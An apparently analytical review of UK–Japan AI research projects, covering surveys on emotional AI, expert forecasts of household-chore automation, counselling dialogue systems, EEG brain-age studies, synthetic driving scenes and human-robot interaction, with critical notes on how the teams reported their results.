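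This was by far the largest sample of the public described by the healthcare project, PATH-AI or Mantello's team, but Mantello's final report does not include any of the survey answers. It refers readers to the team's journal papers, some of which covered much narrower groups, such as students at an international university in Japan and visitors to clinics. The British side also completed a general survey, so the data for a proper comparison should exist.

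The team also held online workshops in February 2022 with 46 people in four groups: young adults, people over 65, people with special needs, and foreign workers. Participants played through an interactive story about a day of living with emotional AI, which helped them discuss its effects without getting stuck on technical details. The report describes the outcome as "Positive reactions. Diverse opinions." It uses the same words for a policy workshop with four participants from the security, health and commercial sectors.

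The evaluators were more critical of this project than of the other three. They praised its 28 papers and 22 conference reports, but found the analysis "somewhat superficial" and regretted the lack of new discoveries. They had hoped to learn whether the British and the Japanese differ in their acceptance of emotional AI, and whether culture or the algorithms explain any difference, but the project gave no specific answer. They also thought the team had not defined emotional AI clearly enough and had neglected the differences between systems that analyse text, speech and faces. These differences matter because someone may be happy for a program to check the tone of an email but not to analyse their face during a meeting.

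### Who will do the housework?

In 2013 two Oxford researchers, Frey and Osborne, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Their study started a long debate about the future of work that left out unpaid work at home. Nobuko Nagase of Ochanomizu University in Tokyo and Ekaterina Hertog, a sociologist at Oxford, studied this work in The Future of Unpaid Work, which ran from January 2020 to December 2023.

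For *The future(s) of unpaid work* (2023), Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues asked 65 AI experts how much of the time people spend on 17 household tasks could be automated. According to Cherwell's *Oxford researchers predict automisation of nearly half of household chores* (2023), 29 of the experts were from the UK and 36 from Japan. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts make separate forecasts, see the group's anonymous results and reasons, and can then revise their answers. All but eight experts revised at least one estimate.

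| Average share of time that could be automated | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| All experts | 27% | 39% |
| British experts | 32% | 42% |
| Japanese experts | 24% | 36% |

The experts thought grocery shopping would be easiest to automate, at 59% within ten years, and physical childcare hardest, at 21%. Housework averaged 44% and care work 28%. The researchers had told them to consider only what was technically possible. Many still objected to automating care on other grounds, such as privacy and the effects on children, and one called it "the very last thing society will ever accept".

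The British experts' ten-year estimates were about a sixth higher than the Japanese ones. The paper's discussion gives this gap as 33%, but that figure matches the gap in the five-year estimates. Individual experts differed far more than the two countries did, with ten-year averages ranging from 9% to 72%.

The national gap also differed by gender. British men were more optimistic than British women, while Japanese men were less optimistic than Japanese women. *家事自動化の実現性に対する技術開発者の意識とその国際比較* (Nagase, Lehdonvirta and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on the same experts, found that Japanese men gave significantly lower estimates than British men for 12 of the 17 tasks. Engineers at Japanese companies gave especially low estimates, even after the researchers allowed for other factors.

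Both papers suggest that many Japanese men take little interest in automating work they rarely do. In time-use surveys, 52% of Japanese men aged 20 to 59 reported doing some domestic work, compared with 88% of British men. Japanese men in the study also wrote that the cost would keep demand low, while one Japanese woman noted that people already pay high prices for good vacuum cleaners and rice cookers. The papers' explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it directly. They picked the experts through searches and contacts, and acknowledged that differences in age could have affected the results.

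If Nagase's team is right, the pessimism affects which products companies develop, because these engineers help choose them. Women might buy machines that men didn't think were worth making. The 2024 paper therefore calls for more women in technology development.

*The future of unpaid work* (Hertog, Fukuda and colleagues, 2023) estimated that automation could save 50–60% of the time people spend on unpaid work. The study matched household tasks with similar paid jobs, such as home cooking with the work of a cook, and used existing estimates of how easily machines could do those jobs. On an average weekday, women aged 20 to 59 could save up to 3.5 hours in Japan and 3 hours in Britain, while men could save 1 hour in Japan and 1.5 in Britain. This could free up to 9.3% of Japanese women and 5.8% of British women to take paid work.

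These figures are best read as upper limits because they assume that households adopt everything the technology makes possible. Frey and Osborne's scores, one of the three sets the team borrowed, also give the probability that a machine could take over a whole job rather than the share of time it would save.

The project then asked the public what they would use. In one experiment, people chose whether to do a task themselves, leave it to their spouse, hire someone, or use a robot or app, while the researchers varied wages and prices. *AIと無償労働の未来* (永瀬, 2023), Nagase's summary of the project, reports that men and women differed little in either country and that most people made economically sensible choices. In a separate survey, willingness to use the technology was high in both countries and highest among the young. It was higher in Britain than in Japan overall, but higher in Japan among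 people aged 65 to 75.

Kokuryo and his advisers gave this project the warmest evaluation of the four. They praised its originality, its data and the attention it received, including from the BBC. Their main criticism was that the team had modelled couples with children and couples caring for a relative, although more and more Japanese people live alone. They also suggested more research on drawbacks such as the loss of privacy. At the start of the project, Hertog had promised to highlight the "emerging vulnerabilities" of handing domestic tasks to AI, as reported in the University of Oxford's *Oxford Social Scientists secure two awards to explore effects of AI*. Nagase's more recent paper with Omori and Usui, *Preferences for Domestic AI and Robots in Japan* (2026), again starts from the burden on married women.

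### How different are the two countries?

The sharpest contrast between the two countries comes from surveys conducted by people outside the four teams. Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which 63% of British respondents agreed that robots and AI steal people's jobs. In a Japanese survey two years later, with slightly different answer options, only 23% agreed. British respondents were also more likely to think that these technologies need careful management (91% to 67%).

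On this evidence, the Japanese were more relaxed about AI than the British. Yet Japanese experts expected less from AI in the home, and Japanese people below retirement age were less willing to use it there. Trust in AI is therefore hard to treat as a single attitude that is stronger in one country than another, because someone who does not fear losing a job to a robot may still not want one at home.

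Economic conditions, rather than tradition, could explain the differences that remain. Lehdonvirta's team points out that Japanese companies brought in new technology in the 1950s and 1960s while offering workers, or at least male workers, better pay and more secure jobs. People who remember automation that way have less reason to fear it. The team also suggests that smaller homes and women's lower wages help to explain why fewer Japanese households own dishwashers. Governments and employers can change these conditions much faster than they can change a culture's view of humanity and machines.

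Most of the evidence also predates the wide use of chatbots. The experts made their forecasts between September 2020 and June 2021, the Japanese patient panel listed its hopes and worries in early 2021, and Mantello's citizens met in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out. PATH-AI's evaluators regretted that the team had concentrated on the current situation and written little about where AI was heading. People who now use AI every day may trust it more or less than they did, and the change may differ between the two countries.

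Researchers could start by revisiting the housework forecasts. Lehdonvirta's team published each expert's predictions and background as open data, and the five-year forecasts can now be checked. A new panel could judge whether the British average of 32% or the Japanese average of 24% was closer. The panel would have to assess what machines can do, because time-use surveys show only what households have chosen to automate.

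## What did the engineering projects build, and how well did it work?

Apart from RECOMP, the trilateral projects were mostly engineering. JST's *Research Achievement Report* (2024), which collects the teams' final reports, describes plenty of datasets and software, and several methods that beat earlier ones on standard tests. It contains much less evidence that any of this work helped patients or made roads safer.

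### Hearing when someone wants to change

PANORAMA was about machines that adapt to the person they are talking to. Yukiko Nakano of Seikei University led it with Elisabeth André of the University of Augsburg and Jean-Claude Martin of Paris-Saclay University. People adapt to each other constantly, for instance by slowing down when a listener looks puzzled. To do the same, a machine has to recognise such signals and choose a suitable response.

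Much of the team's work concerned motivational interviewing, a style of counselling in which the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for changing a habit. Counsellors listen for "change talk", anything a client says that shows they are considering, want or are committed to a change. For example, if a client mentions that she sleeps better when she skips dessert, a counsellor who notices this can ask her to say more.

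For *Detecting Change Talk in Motivational Interviewing using Verbal and Facial Information* (2022), Nakano, Martin and three Japanese colleagues filmed counselling sessions about diet and fitness and labelled what the clients said. Clients who used more change talk were more motivated afterwards. This makes change talk worth detecting, though motivated people may simply talk that way.

The team's best model combined the client's words with their facial expressions and reached an F1 score of 0.65 for change talk. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's detections that are correct, with recall, the share of real change talk that it finds. If clients make 100 statements of change talk, a model that flags 100 statements and is right about 65 of them has an F1 of 0.65, with 35 missed cases and 35 false alarms. A model with this score could help a researcher search recordings, but a machine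 counsellor that relied on it would often respond to the wrong thing.

The task is still hard. In *Leveraging Multimodal Self-Consistency Reasoning in Coding Motivational Interviewing for Alcohol Use Reduction*, Han, Murphy and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model on recordings of students talking about their drinking. The model labelled each statement as arguing for change, against it, or neither, by a vote over twelve of its own answers. Its average F1 across the three categories was 0.46, or 0.50 when it also had a transcript. These scores can't be compared directly with the older model's, because the recordings and the scoring differ, and the newer model had no special training for the task. It was also fairly small, so stronger models may do better. PANORAMA's model did better when it had the speaker's face as well as the words, and the newer model did better when it had the voice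 as well.

### Interviewing people about food

PANORAMA's researchers also tried to make a machine generate better questions. For *Question Generation to Elicit Users’ Food Preferences by Considering the Semantic Content*, Zeng, Nakano and Sakato (2023) collected 118 Japanese text chats in which one person interviewed another about food. They labelled the purpose and content of each question. For instance, they labelled a question about favourite sandwich fillings as one about a positive preference, with the labels "dish", "sandwich" and "ingredient" and a blank for the answer.

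They then fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, by training it further on their own chats. The model learned to write the labels before the question so that it would stick to the purpose of the interview. The researchers compared its questions with those from the human interviewers, a GPT-3 fine-tuned without labels, and ChatGPT, which received only the conversation so far and an instruction to act as the interviewer.

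In the first test, 30 people rated how appropriate each question was. ChatGPT scored about as well as the human interviewers, and both scored clearly higher than either version of GPT-3. In the second test, 160 people rated questions on three more specific criteria. ChatGPT's questions fitted the conversation better than the labelled GPT-3's, and the two did not clearly differ in how deeply they explored what the person had said. But the labelled GPT-3 matched the humans and beat ChatGPT at trying to draw out new information. ChatGPT sometimes just repeated what the person had said and added a suggestion.

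In JST's volume, the team mentions only the result on drawing out information, which makes its model look stronger than it was. The test was also limited, because participants rated single sentences and none of the models interviewed anyone.

The team soon moved from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, which Zeng and Nakano (2025) used without fine-tuning in *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems*. Their system keeps structured notes on the conversation. If a user wants to lose weight but snacks late at night, the system records a goal and a problem, and leaves a blank for the harm the problem does. It then looks up what counsellors did next at similar moments in real sessions, and might select a question about how the snacking affects the user, which GPT-4o then writes.

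In a study with 192 participants, the system's replies followed the principles of motivational interviewing, and it often asked questions that invited change talk. These results do not show whether such conversations change what people eat. PANORAMA's data and main idea stayed in use longer than its model. One version of the new system drew its examples of counsellors' behaviour from five of the 48 diet counselling sessions that Nakano's team had recorded, and its notes serve much the same purpose as the labels in the food interviews.

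### Brain age

The AI-Cog team wanted to find signs of cognitive decline in brain activity and use them to guide mental training for older people. Mihoko Otake-Matsuura of RIKEN led the Japanese side, with partners at the University of Freiburg and the French computing institute INRIA. The team's best-known result concerns electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. EEG is cheaper than a brain scan, and people could use it at home.

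To estimate brain age, researchers train a model to predict age from the EEG recordings of people without signs of disease, then apply it to other people. If a 60-year-old's recording looks like that of a typical 70-year-old, the "brain age gap" is plus ten years. Earlier studies, many of them based on brain scans, had linked a larger gap to dementia, diabetes and early death.

But researchers disagree about what the gap means. It may grow when someone falls ill and shrink when they recover, in which case doctors could use it to track a patient's health. Or genes and early life may determine it, and it would then reveal little about someone's current health.

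*Brain age revisited* (Gemein, Schirrmeister and colleagues, 2024) tested these explanations on recordings from an American hospital. Its model's age estimates for people with normal recordings were off by 6.6 years on average, compared with 7.75 years for the best earlier model on the same data. So EEG does contain a good deal of information about age.

The gap was much less useful for detecting disease. On average, the model underestimated the age of people with abnormal recordings by five years and that of people with normal recordings by one year. If disease ages the brain, the model should have overestimated the age of people with abnormal recordings.

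The researchers then used the gap to classify people as normal or abnormal. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of normal and abnormal cases that the model gets right. Random guessing would score 50%. The preprint of *Brain Age Revisited* (Gemein, Schirrmeister and colleagues, 2023) reported 51% to 54% across four datasets, no better than chance. The published version instead reports about 61% for two datasets, which is better than chance, and 45% and 48% for the other two.

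Even 61% is poor compared with the 86% or more reached by models that detect abnormal activity directly. In the main dataset, a person's actual age was a better predictor than the gap.

The most informative test followed 133 people whose recordings went from normal to abnormal and 136 whose recordings went from abnormal to normal, typically with about two years between recordings. The team found no significant change in the gap in either group. In the published paper, they therefore favour the view that the gap is a stable trait.

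The AI-Cog team wrongly states in its summary in JST's volume that the average gap did not differ significantly between people with normal and abnormal recordings. Both versions of the paper report a significant difference, in the opposite direction from the one the disease theory predicts.

AI-Cog had hoped to use brain signals to guide training, but if the gap doesn't change when someone gets ill or recovers, it probably can't show whether training is working either. The result also shows that a model can get better at predicting age without becoming useful to a doctor.

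It doesn't rule out brain age as a sign of dementia, though, because the abnormal recordings came from people with many conditions, including epilepsy and stroke as well as Alzheimer's disease, and those with normal recordings weren't necessarily healthy. *Source-space EEG alpha activity reveals brain age gaps due to neurodegeneration* (2026) reports the opposite result from 1,228 people in ten countries. Using only alpha waves, one of the brain's main rhythms, the researchers found larger gaps in people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment. But the strongest predictor of the gap was social inequality, not cognition. *NeuroAtlas* (2026), a comparison of newer EEG models, found that brain age gaps from these models had limited clinical value.

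A difference between groups is also not enough for a diagnosis. Gemein's groups differed on average too, but that difference was a poor guide to which group an individual belonged to. AI-Cog's results were more encouraging when its teams looked for impairment directly. The French team won an international competition on dementia screening in 2022, using recordings of the brain's magnetic fields. The Japanese team and Polish colleagues could distinguish people with mild cognitive impairment from healthy people by their EEG, but only in a small pilot study.

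### When the data are wrong

The brain-age researchers also had to deal with hospital files that gave conflicting ages for the same patient. Some ages were off by ten years, and a few by a hundred. The team discarded recordings where the sources disagreed by more than a year, which cut one dataset from 933 recordings to 621.

Statistical Safeguarding, one of the four projects in the 2025 UK–Japan call, addresses this kind of problem. Takashi Ishida of the University of Tokyo and Wenkai Xu of the University of Warwick plan to model mathematically how data become corrupted, work out how this affects what a system learns, and develop ways to limit the damage. According to JST, they want systems that stay reliable even when the data are poor. If they succeed, researchers might be able to use some of the recordings that they now have to discard. All four projects from the 2025 call are at an early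 stage.

### Creating dangerous roads

TOSAI, short for "Understanding and Creating Dynamic 3D Worlds towards Safer AI", aimed to generate footage of dangerous situations that self-driving cars need to handle, such as a child running into the road at dusk. Developers have little film of such situations and can't safely stage them. Ko Nishino of Kyoto University, Carsten Rother of Heidelberg University and David Picard of the École des Ponts led the project.

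The team's method starts from a real image, such as a dashcam frame of someone crossing in front of fast traffic. Software estimates how far away each part of the scene is and works out the pedestrian's posture as a three-dimensional skeleton. An image generator then uses these to produce new versions of the scene, such as in different light or weather. Developers could test a self-driving system on these images to check whether it still detects the pedestrian.

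The project produced several of the parts for this, including ControlNet-XS, which steers an image generator with a guide image, such as a map of distances. The team reported outstanding results with a fraction of the parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) that competing methods needed. Another tool estimates the position of the hands and face as well as the body, which could help a car recognise that a pedestrian is looking at their phone.

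TOSAI also found a way to detect blind spots, the parts of the road that a driver or camera can't see, such as the area behind a parked van. The software estimates distances in a driving video, identifies the road, and tracks the camera's movement. It uses this information to create examples of hidden road, then trains a model on them to predict blind spots in new videos. Nobody has to mark the blind spots by hand, so the method can learn from large amounts of ordinary footage. A car could use the predictions to warn its driver, or to slow down where a child might step out.

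The team showed that it could generate dangerous scenes and find blind spots, but not yet that this work made cars safer. It asked whether a self-driving car would still recognise the danger in the altered scenes, but its final report doesn't describe testing one. Such a test would need careful checks, since a car might miss a generated pedestrian simply because the image looks wrong. The researchers would also have to show that training on generated scenes improves how a car drives on real roads.

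Tracking hands and faces matters for sign language too, because signers use both to convey meaning. Understanding Multilingual Communication Spaces (UMCS), another of the 2025 projects, aims to translate live between spoken and signed languages, help deaf and hearing people learn to sign, and enable users of British and Japanese Sign Language to understand each other. Mayumi Bono of Japan's National Institute of Informatics and Richard Bowden of the University of Surrey lead the project, and the core team includes deaf researchers. The team plans to capture and analyse natural conversations with lightweight augmented-reality glasses and AI, then use what it learns to build the translation system. Natural conversations are hard to analyse because people interrupt each other, look away and leave sentences unfinished.

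### Robots that work with people

AI4HRI (Artificial Intelligence for Human-Robot Interaction) received ¥36m, the second-largest Japanese grant in the trilateral call. Takayuki Kanda of Kyoto University led it with Michael Beetz of Bremen University and Aurélie Clodic of the French research organisation CNRS. According to JST, robots that deal with people lacked three abilities: reasoning with knowledge, learning social skills, and planning and carrying out actions with a person. Each group specialised in one, and the project aimed to combine all three in a single open-source system.

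A robot helping an elderly man lay the table needs three abilities to avoid getting in his way. It needs to know where the plates are and that he can't reach them. It needs the social skills to judge how close to stand and when to speak. And it needs to adapt its plan to his if he starts with the glasses instead of the plates.

Combining the three parts is harder than building each one separately, because a mistake in one part spreads to the others. If the robot wrongly believes that the man wants to sit down, it may carry out a plan that is useless to him. A good test of AI4HRI's design would therefore have people work with the robot on an ordinary task, and compare the whole system with versions that each lack one part.

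The CHIRON team wanted to let people confined to bed operate a robot themselves, for example to fetch a bottle of water and fill a glass. In experiments with a virtual-reality control system, operators grasped objects more efficiently and with less effort when the robot helped choose and complete the grip.

The 2025 project CHARISM will study similar questions in factories. Natsuki Yamanobe of Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology and Niels Lohse of the University of Birmingham plan to set up a joint centre for research on teams of people and AI systems, workers' wellbeing and ethical design. The attention to wellbeing is welcome, as engineers usually judge factory robots by speed and cost. But measuring wellbeing could easily turn into monitoring workers, which was Mantello's concern about emotional AI in offices. That risk will depend largely on what the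 researchers measure and who can see the results.

### Learners, drug side effects and ocean data

LeCycl ("Learning Cyclotron") developed ways to sense how well people are learning, help them master a subject and encourage them to teach others. Its French team built a tool that records speech and eye movements together, and created a database of 75 speakers to study how French and Japanese learners read English.

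KEEPHA aimed to extract reports of drug side effects from texts in several languages and combine them in a knowledge base, which could reveal problems that are hard to spot in any one country. To do this, the software has to distinguish symptoms reported as side effects from symptoms reported as the reason for taking the drug.

EDDA worked on "signatures", which summarise a series of measurements mathematically while keeping information about the order of events. The team found a way to average the signatures of several series and published the code. Its Japanese members used signatures to check the quality of ocean measurements.

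### What people still use

The trilateral projects' most durable products are probably their tools and data. PANORAMA improved NOVA, a program for labelling video of human behaviour. NOVA had more than 4,260 downloads by the end of the project. The team also prepared recordings of experts talking to novices for a 2023 international competition to estimate how engaged each speaker was. Zeng and Nakano have released the code and data for their counselling system. French and German members of AI-Cog published software for comparing brain-age models, and Gemein's team used it to test its own. TOSAI released its body-tracking models, and its research on depth cameras led to rabbitAI, a company with 12 employees.

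The language models became outdated fastest. In the comparison the PANORAMA team published in 2023, ChatGPT already had better overall ratings than the team's fine-tuned GPT-3. GPT-4o, which replaced it, is now old too.

In JST's volume, the RECOMP, LeCycl and EDDA teams each list at least one main paper with authors from all three countries in the trilateral call. The PANORAMA, AI-Cog, TOSAI and CHIRON teams list joint papers only between pairs of countries. These lists are selective, so other three-country papers may exist. Some of the pairs worked closely. TOSAI's French-Japanese work on finding a camera's position from reflections on shiny objects, such as cars, began when Vincent Lepetit of the French team spent a month in Nishino's laboratory in Kyoto.
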